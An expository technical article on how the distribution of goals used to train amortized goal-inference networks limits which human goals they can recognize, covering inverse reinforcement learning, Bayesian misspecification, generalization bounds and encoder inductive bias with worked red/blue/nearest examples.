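# How the training distribution of goals limits which human goals a learner can recognize

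## Training a system to infer what someone wants

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from their actions. Someone who sees a neighbor heading for a closed door with both arms full quickly infers that the neighbor wants to go through, and opens the door. Engineers would like robots and software assistants to do the same. One way is to train a neural network on many simulated people, whose goals the engineers choose, until it can identify a simulated person's goal after a few actions. When the network is then used with real people, the goals it can recognize depend on which goals the simulated people had and how often each goal appeared.

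Researchers usually represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state, or to every action in every state. Higher numbers mean the person wants that state or action more. The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A person with reward function $r$ acts to maximize the expected value of $r(s_0,a_0) + \beta r(s_1,a_1) + \beta^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

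In many systems the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation:

$$r(s,a) = \theta_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_K f_K(s,a).$$

The weights $\theta$ represent how much the person cares about each feature. For a driver, the features might be travel time, distance and steepness. If scenery is not among the features, no setting of the weights can represent a taste for scenic roads. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published real-world use of reward inference, to their knowledge. A team used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

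### From behavior back to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, infers a reward function from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that earns high reward. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

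Behavior rarely singles out one reward. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), an expert in a certain state always picks an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice. More generally, for any function $h$ of the state, adding the discounted expected value of $h$ at the next state to the reward and subtracting $h$ at the present state leaves the best behavior unchanged. Rawat and Rust point out that this ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes, because two rewards that agree on every observed action can then recommend different actions.

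An IRL method also needs a *behavioral model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward acts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, in which people mostly choose good actions and sometimes make mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

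Given such a model, Bayes' rule turns behavior into a graded opinion about goals. Write $g$ for a goal and $b$ for the observed behavior. Then

$$p(g \mid b) \propto p(b \mid g)\, p(g).$$

The *prior* $p(g)$ is the probability of each goal before the person has done anything. The behavioral model gives the likelihood $p(b \mid g)$. The *posterior*, the probability of each goal given the behavior, is the product of the two, rescaled to sum to one. The *support* of the prior is the set of goals to which it gives more than zero probability. A goal outside the support has zero posterior probability whatever the person does, because its likelihood is multiplied by zero.

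Someone has to choose the prior, and that choice is a guess about what kind of thing the person wants. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution when nothing is known about the rewards, a distribution peaked at zero when most states probably matter little, and one with peaks at the low and high ends when only a few states are likely to be targets.

### Paying for the inference in advance

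Exact Bayesian inference over rewards is slow because scoring each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem to predict how a person with that reward would behave. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the original algorithm may have to do this thousands of times for a single set of demonstrations. Each planning problem can also be large. A world described by six quantities at ten levels each has a million states, and in a standard solution method, the arithmetic in each round grows with the cube of the number of states.

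*Amortized* inference does this work in advance. Engineers simulate many cases and train a network to map observations straight to conclusions, so each new case takes only one pass through the network. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the term comes from accounting, because the computation used in training is spread across later analyses. After training, drawing samples from a posterior often takes milliseconds, according to the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025). In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report speed-ups of more than 200 times on small prediction problems and more than 10,000 times on the specialized task of extrapolating the learning curves of machine-learning models. Those figures come from statistical prediction, not from reading people's goals, but speed also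 matters for an assistant that has to respond while the person is still crossing the room.

### The training loop

Amortized goal inference comes out of a loop that looks much the same from one system to the next:

1. Draw a goal from the *training family*, the set of goals the designer has chosen, each with its own chance of coming up.
2. Put a simulated person with that goal into an environment and record what the person does.
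3. Show the network part of the recording and have it predict the goal, or have it act on the person's behalf.
4. Score the output against the true goal, which the program knows because it drew it, and adjust the network's weights to improve the score.
5. Go back to the start with a fresh goal.

ToMnet, which models other agents from their past behavior, and the network in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) both make predictions. When the network acts instead, researchers often describe the situation as an *assistance game*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person can see. Both know the distribution from which the goal was drawn, and the robot updates a posterior over candidate goals after each of the person's actions.

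*AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant in this way alongside simulated builders who have a structure in mind, and the assistant places about a quarter of the structure itself. In most pairings with a simulated builder that behaves differently from the one it trained with, the structure is at least as complete as when the builder works alone, and the builder takes fewer actions. That test changed how the simulated people built, so it doesn't show whether the assistant can follow people who want a different kind of thing.

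The loop closely resembles *meta-reinforcement learning* (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In meta-RL, too, a program samples a task, lets the agent adapt to it, and then updates how the agent adapts. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) observe that this moves human effort from writing the learning algorithm to building the training environments. They add that a learner fitted closely to its training tasks adapts faster to similar tasks but may generalize less well to others.

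### How the choice of goals becomes the prior

Nowhere in the loop does anyone write down a prior. The network acquires one anyway, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose the network outputs a probability $q(g \mid b)$ for each goal, and training minimizes the average of $-\log q(g \mid b)$ over the simulated cases. For any particular behavior $b$, the average loss is

$$\sum_g p(g \mid b)\,\bigl[-\log q(g \mid b)\bigr],$$

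where $p(g \mid b)$ is the share of cases with behavior $b$ in which the goal was $g$. This sum is smallest when $q(g \mid b)$ equals $p(g \mid b)$ for every goal. By Bayes' rule, that share is proportional to $p(b \mid g)\,p(g)$, and both factors now have a concrete meaning: $p(b \mid g)$ is the behavior of the simulator, and $p(g)$ is the frequency with which the program drew each goal in the first step of the loop.

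Suppose the program that generates the training data draws people who want coffee nine times as often as people who want tea. If someone walks toward a kitchen in a way that fits both goals equally well, a perfectly trained network assigns 90 percent probability to coffee, though the designer may have chosen the nine-to-one ratio arbitrarily. Müller and colleagues base a research program on this effect. They train networks only on artificial data, and a practitioner who wants a network to assume something about the world adds examples of it to the data generator. They treat this as a convenience, which it is for a statistician who knows the domain well. It is more worrying with human goals, because the designer has limited knowledge of what people want.

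The calculation determines the network's output only for behavior that the simulator produces. If a real person does something no simulated person ever did, the training loss doesn't constrain the output, which depends instead on how the network happens to generalize.

The prior can be changed after training, within limits. *PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard amortized network needs retraining when the prior changes, and offers a way around this for one class of networks. The method multiplies the learned posterior by the ratio of the new prior to the training prior. This helps only where the training prior has appreciable probability, because elsewhere the network was trained too little for its output to be worth reweighting. An engineer can therefore adjust a trained system to reflect that tea is more popular than it appeared in training, but has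 to retrain the system to add lemonade.

Some researchers have the network learn its prior from demonstrations of many related tasks, so the designer doesn't have to write a simulator. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) do this in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and can then infer a reward for a new task from a few demonstrations. They reason that a robot moving through a home should nearly always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people, so it need not relearn these preferences each time. But they make the assumption, which they call standard, that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

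An informal proposal on an online AI alignment forum would take this approach to its limit by training a system in a virtual environment full of artificial agents, scoring it on how well it fulfills each agent's values, and then letting it learn human values. One objection was that a value learner trained on artificial agents might not transfer to people. A commenter gave the example of a smoker who would like to quit. If no agent in training had an addiction it wanted to be rid of, the system will conclude that the smoker wants to keep smoking while complaining about it. This error comes at least partly from $p(b \mid g)$, the simulator's model of how people act on their goals. Another participant was more hopeful, citing a robot hand that learned in simulations with widely varied physics and then worked in reality. The comparison is limited because engineers can list the physical quantities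 to vary, such as friction and mass, but nobody has a comparable list for what people want.

### Three ways for a goal to be new

"It might not transfer" can describe several situations, and a toy problem from Beck and colleagues helps to separate them. An agent starts at the center of a circle of radius one. In each training task, the target is at some point on the circle, and the agent must learn to find it quickly.

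A target at an angle that training never happened to sample is a *new goal inside the trained range*. The agent has trained on nearby targets on both sides of it, and the training family includes it if we take that family to be the whole circle.

A target two units from the center is a *known kind of goal with a parameter outside the trained range*. The goal is still to reach a place, but the target's distance from the center differs from the single distance used in every training task.

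Now suppose the goal is to arrive quietly, or after someone else has left. This is a *goal that depends on a new feature*, meaning a feature that never mattered in training. The agent may have been able to hear its own footsteps during training, but it had no reason to connect them with success.

Goals with an out-of-range parameter and goals with a new feature are both *out-of-family goals*, meaning that the training family does not contain them. The weighted-sum notation represents them the same way, because a feature that never mattered in training had a weight of zero in every task, and any other weight is out of range. But a network trained on tasks where a weight varied between 1 and 2 has learned to infer that weight from behavior, and might be able to infer a weight of 3. If the weight was always zero, the network got no practice inferring it.

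The usual way of testing a trained network does not reveal these differences. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs. Engineers test it on pictures held back from training. A good score shows that the classifier did not merely memorize the training pictures, but not whether it could tell a cat from a horse. Similarly, a goal-inference network's good score on held-back goals from its own training family does not show whether it could recognize goals outside that family.

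A simple example helps compare the different kinds of evidence. An assistant watches a person in a room with one red object and one blue object, at distances that vary from room to room. The person walks to one of them. Every simulated person in the assistant's training wanted either red objects or blue ones, and the assistant has become very good at telling which. It then watches someone who wants whichever object is nearest, regardless of color.

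The assistant could see the distances in every training room, but nobody's goal in training depended on distance. When the nearest object is red, a person who wants the nearest object walks exactly as someone who wants red objects would, and the assistant may well report a wish for red objects. Reading a goal from outside the training family as a member of that family is a *misassignment*. The error does no harm as long as the red object is nearer. In the next room the blue object is nearer, and the assistant goes to the far wall to fetch the red one.

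## What exact Bayesian inference does with a goal the prior leaves out

More training on the same simulated people would not stop the assistant from crossing the room for the red object, because an exact Bayesian reasoner with the same prior would make the same mistake. Real networks can depart from exact Bayesian inference, and some trained transformers beat the exact Bayesian estimator on regression tasks outside their training family. Exact inference is still the place to start because training pushes networks toward it.

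### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian inference

A network that has to name the goal does best by reporting the posterior under its training family. Many systems never name a goal. They only predict what comes next, or act and collect reward. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show that the same pressure applies to them. Suppose a program draws a goal $g$ and generates observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and the network predicts each observation from everything before it, written $x_{<t}$. If the penalty at each step is $-\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the average penalty is lowest when

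$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_g p(g \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid g, x_{<t}).$$

Each goal in the training family contributes a prediction, weighted by its current posterior probability. The training tasks serve as the network's hypotheses, although no engineer programmed them in. When the training signal is reward, the optimum is the *Bayes-optimal* policy, which achieves the highest average reward across the training tasks and explores exactly as much as that requires.

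The argument assumes that the true task is among the hypotheses, which statisticians call the *realizable* case, and that training finds the optimum. Ortega and colleagues list generalization outside the training distribution as an open problem.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the second assumption in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks simple enough that they could compute the exact Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting each of 20 flips of a coin whose hidden bias was drawn from a prior. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two levers with unknown payouts. The team trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, ten times on each task and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes. The networks' predictions and rewards were "virtually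 indistinguishable" from those of the exact solution.

In one version of the coin task, every bias is equally likely, and in another, most coins rarely land heads. After heads, tails, heads, the exact predictor gives the next flip a 3/5 probability of heads in the first version and 1/3 in the second. Two networks of the same design, trained on the two versions, would therefore make different predictions from the same three flips.

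Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the networks with the running tallies that an exact predictor keeps. They could reproduce the networks' outputs well from the exact predictor's states, and the exact predictor's outputs somewhat less well from the networks' states, probably because the networks also keep details they don't need, such as the order of the flips. Networks with access to only the last few steps did much worse. A later paper, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, reports that trained networks can also match two general Bayesian predictors on data whose statistics change over time.

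These tasks are far simpler than inferring a person's goal, and the test tasks in the 2020 experiments came from the same prior as the training tasks. Mikulik and colleagues caution that on harder problems the network may be unable to represent the best solution, or training may not find it. Given their results, exact inference under the training family is a reasonable first model of a well-trained goal-inference network, at least for behavior like that seen in training.

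### Zero times anything

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow as a comparison of two goals:

$$\frac{p(g_1 \mid b)}{p(g_2 \mid b)} = \frac{p(b \mid g_1)}{p(b \mid g_2)} \times \frac{p(g_1)}{p(g_2)}.$$

A goal outside the support of the prior stays at zero probability however long the learner watches, because the posterior after one room serves as the prior for the next. If someone walked to the nearest object a thousand times in a row, an exact reasoner whose prior contains only "wants red" and "wants blue" would still give "wants the nearest" zero probability.

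The posterior probabilities must still sum to one, so all of the probability is divided among the goals that the prior does contain. Each goal's share is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of the observed behavior under that goal.

### The closest wrong goal

Suppose the simulated people in training sometimes chose the wrong object. Those who wanted red walked to the red object 90 percent of the time and to the blue one otherwise, and those who wanted blue did the reverse. The assistant starts with equal priors on the two goals and watches a real person make 20 choices. This person always takes the nearest object, which is red in 12 rooms and blue in 8.

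Each red choice multiplies the odds in favor of "wants red" by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and each blue choice divides them by 9. After all 20, the odds are

$$\frac{0.9^{12} \times 0.1^{8}}{0.1^{12} \times 0.9^{8}} = 9^{4} = 6{,}561.$$

The assistant becomes 99.98 percent sure that the person wants red objects, although neither hypothesis is true. It then predicts with probability 0.90 that the person will choose the red object in the next room, even if the blue object is right beside them.

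More data would make matters worse. The quantity that governs this is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a distribution $q$ predicts data that actually come from a distribution $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is an average over the true distribution, so it is large when a hypothesis treats a common event as nearly impossible.

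If the nearest object is red in 60 percent of rooms over the long run, and the assistant records only the color chosen, then $D$ from the truth to "wants red" is $0.6 \log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 \log(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. For "wants blue" it is about 0.75. The logarithm of the odds favoring "wants red" over "wants blue" is a sum with one term for each room, so by the law of large numbers its average per room approaches the difference between the two divergences, about 0.44. The odds therefore grow exponentially. After 100 rooms with 60 red choices, they are $9^{20}$, or about 12 quintillion, to one.

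For a short list of goals, that is the entire argument. A family with continuously varying preference weights contains infinitely many goals, and there the mathematics is harder. Robert Berk studied the limiting behavior of the posterior under a false model in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, and showed how fast. Their main theorem requires the following:

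- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- Some hypothesis in the family has the smallest divergence from the truth, and that divergence is finite.
- The prior gives enough probability to hypotheses that do nearly as well as the closest one.
- The family is not too complex, in the sense that a limited number of suitable sets can cover the hypotheses at any given distance from the closest one.
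- No hypothesis has an infinite average likelihood ratio to the closest one.

The condition on the prior is not enough by itself. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual assumption about prior probability near the closest hypothesis holds, but further assumptions are needed for the posterior to concentrate there.

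Human behavior fits the first condition only loosely. The steps of a single walk depend on one another, and people get tired or change their minds. Choices in separate rooms are closer to independent. The theorem also describes what happens as data accumulate without limit, but an assistant usually has to act after a few observations. In the color example, though, 20 choices are enough for near certainty.

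The finite-divergence condition matters for goal inference because, if the simulated people never slipped, "wants red" would give a blue choice zero probability. One red choice and one blue choice would then eliminate both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule would give 0/0. Allowing for mistakes makes inference workable with fallible people, but it also lets the assistant keep inferring the wrong goal despite contrary evidence, because it can treat every trip to a blue object as a slip.

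"Closest" here refers only to predictions in the situations the assistant has observed, not to how similar two goals are in purpose or how much harm would follow from confusing them. In a home where the blue object is nearer 60 percent of the time, the assistant would conclude that the same person loves blue.

When red and blue are equally likely to be nearer, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, yet the odds can still move far from even. They depend on the difference between the number of red and blue choices, and over 100 rooms chance typically pushes that difference to around 10. A difference of 10 changes the odds by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, so the assistant could become almost certain that one person wants red and another wants blue, when both take whatever is nearest.

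A false model can still lead to a true conclusion. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that in a standard regression problem, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still recover the right curve. By analogy, an assistant with a slightly wrong model of human mistakes might still identify a goal that its prior contains. The analogy is weak, because Schwarzer and colleagues cite results in which tiny errors in the behavioral model produce very large errors in the inferred reward. It also doesn't extend to "wants the nearest", because the assistant's prior leaves that goal out, while the prior in the regression problem included the right curve.

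### High confidence with a poor fit

Suppose a different person makes only four choices, and all four are red. The odds for "wants red" are again $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, so the posterior is the same as it was after 12 red and 8 blue choices. This is true even though "wants red" fits the four choices very well and the earlier 20 badly, since it predicts red 90 percent of the time, or about 18 times in 20.

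A posterior compares hypotheses only with each other. Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's score by the total, so the posterior doesn't show whether all the scores were low. Here "wants red" gives the 20 choices in their observed order a probability of about 3 in a billion. A hypothesis that predicted the nearest object 90 percent of the time would give them about 12 percent. Comparing the two would expose the problem, but the assistant can't do that without the missing hypothesis. A separate test of how well "wants red" fits the 20 choices could also reveal the problem, but it would have to be added to the inference.

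If the assistant also estimated how often the person slips, its mistake would be harder to notice. It would conclude that the person wants red but fails to choose it 40 percent of the time, which exactly matches the long-run share of red choices. The assistant would then mistake someone with a consistent goal for someone with a different goal and poor self-control.

Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026) warn in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* that when a simulator misrepresents reality, the posterior can concentrate on "pseudo-true regions" that need not correspond to anything meaningful. Working with networks that compute posteriors in a single pass, they raise the likelihood to a power $\beta$, which they call a temperature. A value below 1 gives each observation less weight. With a power of one half, the assistant's odds for red would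 fall from 6,561 to 1 down to 81 to 1. Tempering doesn't add a goal to the prior, so the assistant would become certain more slowly but would still favor red, and enough further rooms would restore its certainty.

### A guarantee inside the training distribution

The strongest formal guarantee for a trained goal-inference network comes from Schwarzer and colleagues, whose method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains a network on pairs of observed behavior and known rewards. Training minimizes the squared error between predicted and true rewards at sampled states. The prediction that minimizes squared error is an average, so the network's target is

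$$\bar r(s \mid b) = \sum_g p(g \mid b)\, r_g(s),$$

the rewards of the training family weighted by their posterior probabilities. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that as the number of training tasks grows, the inferred reward converges to this average at every state and for every behavior in the support of the training data. Acting optimally for the average reward is also the best policy available to someone still unsure which goal is the true one, because expected total reward depends linearly on the reward function.

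Small errors in the inferred reward cause a limited loss. If the inferred reward is within $\delta$ of the average at every state, the resulting policy loses at most $2\delta/(1-\beta)$ in total discounted reward, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. With $\beta = 0.99$ and an error of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2.

The theorem's technical assumptions require that states, actions and network parameters lie in closed and bounded sets, that total rewards be bounded, and that the rewards and the network's outputs be continuous. The theorem also makes more demanding assumptions about training, namely that the network can represent the average reward, that training finds the global minimum of the error, and that the sampled states cover every state the person or the assistant could reach. The team's robot-arm experiments show why coverage matters. When the labeled states missed regions that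 a policy later explored, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit without completing the task.

For a goal outside the training family, the assumption that matters most is that the new person's behavior and reward come from the same joint distribution as the training pairs. People don't have to behave rationally. The network can learn from gestures or systematic mistakes, as long as the same kinds of behavior go with the same goals in training and in use.

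The person who wants the nearest object violates this assumption, but the network can't detect this because every walk to a red or a blue object also occurs in training. The behavior therefore lies within the support, and the formula for $\bar r$ still determines what an ideally trained network will output. After the 20 choices, the formula assigns a weight of 0.99985 to the reward for red objects and 0.00015 to the reward for blue ones. The output can be a reward that no simulated person had, such as equal liking for red and blue after one choice of each, but it is always an average of the training rewards. Neither of those rewards depends on distance, so the output can't either, and better training only makes the network converge more reliably on the wrong answer for this person.

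For behavior outside the support, such as pacing out both distances before choosing, the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Bounds on the loss when tasks change

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives limits on how much performance an agent can lose when its new tasks come from a different distribution than its training tasks. Let $P$ be the distribution of training tasks and $Q$ the distribution of new ones, with rewards between 0 and 1. The expected drop in total reward is at most

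$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\left[\sqrt{2D(P \,\|\, Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2I_1}{n}} + \sqrt{2I_2}\,\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training tasks. $I_1$ measures how much the learned parameters depend on the particular tasks in the training set, and $I_2$ measures how much each adapted policy depends, on average, on the details of its task. Training on more tasks from the same distribution reduces the middle term but not the first, which comes from training on the wrong distribution.

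Liu's second step splits the divergence into separate contributions from the starting state, the effects of actions, and the reward. Earlier bounds combined them. If new users live in the same kind of home as the simulated users and differ only in what they want, the first two contributions are zero and only the mismatch in rewards remains.

Suppose half the simulated people wanted red and half wanted blue, while real users divide equally among red, blue and nearest. Then $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is $\log 1.5$, about 0.41, and the first term alone allows a drop of $0.90/(1-\beta)$. The largest possible drop is $1/(1-\beta)$, so the bound rules out almost nothing. If every real user wanted the nearest object, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would rule out nothing.

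These guarantees are upper limits on the loss, so an agent may do far better even when the guarantee is weak. They also apply to agents that receive rewards while adapting to a new task. Such an agent can discover that its usual strategies earn nothing, but an assistant that only watches someone walk across a room gets no such signal.

To avoid infinite divergences, Liu also analyzes agents that train on a broad set of tasks and then face only a subset of them. In that setting, adding training tasks can loosen the bound if few of them resemble the tasks the agent later faces. Widening the family of simulated goals therefore does not guarantee better performance on a particular person's goal, although exact inference can find that goal only if the family includes it.

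### Rare goals and absent goals

Evidence can raise the probability of a goal with a tiny prior, but not of one with a prior of zero. Suppose "wants the nearest" is in the training family, simulated people with this goal also slip 10 percent of the time, and the rest of the prior is split evenly between "wants red" and "wants blue". In the 12 rooms where the red object is nearer, "wants the nearest" and "wants red" make the same prediction. Each of the 8 rooms where the blue object is nearer favors "wants the nearest" over "wants red" by a factor of 9, for a combined factor of $9^8$, about 43 million.

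| Prior probability of "wants the nearest" | Odds against "wants red" after the 20 choices |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 43 million to 1 in favor of nearest |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 86,000 to 1 in favor of nearest |
| 1 in a million | about 86 to 1 in favor of nearest |
| 1 in a billion | about 12 to 1 in favor of red |
| 0 | no probability for nearest |

Even with a prior of one in a billion, two more rooms with the blue object nearer would put the true goal ahead. Each further tenfold cut in the prior requires only about one more such room. If the prior is zero, the true goal can't get ahead, however many rooms the learner sees.

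A goal that is only rare in the designer's program can be effectively absent from what a trained network learns, because the network learns the prior from a finite sample. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 training tasks in their main experiments. If a program draws a certain goal once in every thousand tasks on average, a training set of that size has a 28 percent chance of not containing it. If the goal appears only once or twice, the network has little data on how people with that goal behave, and ignoring the goal adds almost nothing to the average training loss.

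Designers can compensate only for unusual goals they have thought of. They can sample these goals more often in training than they expect them to occur in practice, then correct the prior with the kind of reweighting that Yang and colleagues propose.

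## How a network's inductive bias shapes its response to unfamiliar goals

An exact Bayesian reasoner applies one rule to everything it observes, but training pushes a network toward that rule only on behavior the simulator produces. Many functions fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. The network's architecture and the training procedure determine which one it computes. This tendency to settle on one function when others fit just as well is the network's *inductive bias*.

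### Same training, different answers

Suppose every simulated person in training makes exactly five choices between red and blue objects, and slips 10 percent of the time as before. After $R$ red and $B$ blue choices, the odds for "wants red" are $9^{R-B}$ to 1. One network could compute these odds by scoring each room and adding the scores, and another by averaging the scores and multiplying by five. The two networks give identical answers on five choices, so no training case can distinguish them.

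Both networks are then shown the person who always takes the nearest object, and who makes 12 red and 8 blue choices. The adding network gives odds of $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, as the exact reasoner does. The averaging network computes an average of $4/20$, multiplies it by five, and gives odds of 9 to 1. Both favor the wrong goal, but the adding network assigns it a probability of 99.98 percent and the averaging network 90 percent. Departing from Bayes' rule makes the averaging network less confident in the wrong goal here, but it also means the network stops growing more confident about people who really do want red.

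*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), the paper on a software library for amortized inference, describes the general problem by comparing amortized networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a posterior by repeatedly evaluating the model for one set of data. If MCMC converges, it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, however badly that model describes the world. By contrast, when real data differ enough from an amortized network's training simulations, its output can drift away from that posterior and instead reflect the training distribution and the network's inductive biases. Its probabilities may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

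This is a warning from people who build such networks, not a theorem, and it leaves open which way a network will drift. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, writing that extrapolation often produces overconfident or misleading posteriors. Their remedy is to concentrate training on simulations that resemble the data at hand, which gives up much of the speed that made amortization attractive.

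An alternative is to use a broader simulator, and *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) links a network's accuracy directly to the range of its simulations. But Kelly and colleagues cite a detailed model of a brain cell in which 99.98 percent of the simulations drawn from a broad prior contained undefined measurements. A network trained on such data uses much of its capacity on cases that will never come up.

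### Why an encoder may discard what it later needs

Drift concerns unfamiliar behavior, but there is also an argument that networks will misread unfamiliar goals even when the behavior looks ordinary. It starts from how engineers usually build these networks. An *encoder* compresses the observed behavior into a short list of numbers, and an *output stage* uses them to estimate the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network of this form, in which one part encodes the demonstrations and the other uses that encoding to predict the reward in a given state.

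Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, give a formula for what compression costs. Let $g$ be the goal, $b$ the behavior and $z$ the summary. If the output stage makes the best possible use of $z$, the extra training loss is

$$I(g;b) - I(g;z),$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The cost is zero when the summary retains everything the behavior reveals about which *training* goal is present.

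If the only goals in training are "wants red" and "wants blue", the number of red choices minus the number of blue ones is enough to infer the goal. An encoder can therefore discard the distances in every room without doing worse in training. If it does, it produces the same summary for a person who took the nearest object 20 times, 12 of them red, and a person who wanted red but slipped 8 times out of 20. No output stage can then tell the two people apart, however well it is trained afterwards.

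That much is a deduction, but it is a conjecture that a real encoder *will* discard the distances, because training allows this without requiring it. The small recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied seem to have kept the order of the coin flips, which was irrelevant to their task. An encoder might likewise keep the distances by accident, particularly if it has spare capacity.

Training can also fail to preserve information that does matter. Olischläger and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing trap. If one part of the summary carries no information about some aspect of the goal early in training, the output stage learns to give that part no weight. But the signal that would train the encoder to improve that part passes back through the output stage, and its strength is proportional to that weight. The signal is therefore close to zero, the summary stays uninformative, and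 the network falls back on the prior for that aspect of the goal. The derivation shows that such a state is nearly stationary, meaning that training escapes it slowly if at all.

The analysis covers familiar data and goals that varied in training. The fix adds an objective that trains the summary to predict the quantities of interest directly. This can help the summary capture a neglected goal that appears in the training data, but it does not train the encoder to track a preference that no simulated person had.

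Keeping the distances would not be enough either, because the output stage has also learned only from familiar goals. If it divides probability between "red" and "blue", it cannot report "nearest", so its design forces it to misassign that goal. A network like Schwarzer and colleagues' is less restricted because it predicts a number for any state. It could in principle produce a reward that depends on distance, but it had no training examples of when to do that.

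In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of artificial agents. Each agent belonged to one of three types and preferred one of four objects. ToMnet's encoder could describe an agent in eight dimensions, but training favored descriptions that carried less information. After training, two dimensions represented the agent's type and two represented its preferred object. The other four matched the prior for every agent, so they carried no information.

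Rabinowitz and colleagues had added a penalty on the amount of information in the description. Without it, they found it difficult to see any structure in the eight dimensions. The four empty dimensions therefore show what an encoder does under this penalty, and don't establish whether an ordinary encoder would also discard everything its training tasks didn't need.

In the same experiment, agents that could see their surroundings but had no memory fell into two clusters that nobody had planned. One cluster followed walls by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule. This difference helped ToMnet predict behavior, which was its task. A network that has to predict what people do next therefore benefits from retaining more information than one that only has to name their goals. Training to predict behavior wouldn't have helped with the nearest object, though, because the simulated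 people in that example never let distance affect where they went.

### Goals made of familiar parts

Inductive bias can also help a network recognize unfamiliar goals. Suppose a goal consists of six preferences, each with five possible strengths. There are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ such goals but only 30 combinations of a preference and a strength. Unlike a network that treats each goal as an indivisible item, a network that infers each preference separately could learn these 30 combinations and then recognize thousands of goals that were not in its training data.

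ToMnet represents an agent's type and its favorite object along separate dimensions, which might help it recognize unfamiliar pairings of the two. The experiment didn't test this, because all twelve pairings appeared in ToMnet's training data. The agents in the test set were new only in that they came from separate training runs of their own.

Even if networks do learn goals in parts, reusable parts help most with new goals inside the trained range. If some simulated people in training traded color off against distance, a person who cares only about distance would have a new goal made of familiar parts. But the network would have no part for distance to reuse if distance never mattered to anyone in training.

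### Borrowing human similarities

An encoder could learn the distinctions it needs for unfamiliar goals from a source other than the goal-inference tasks, such as human similarity judgments. People's judgments about which situations are alike presumably reflect things they care about. A network that started from a representation with the same similarities might keep distinctions that its training tasks don't require.

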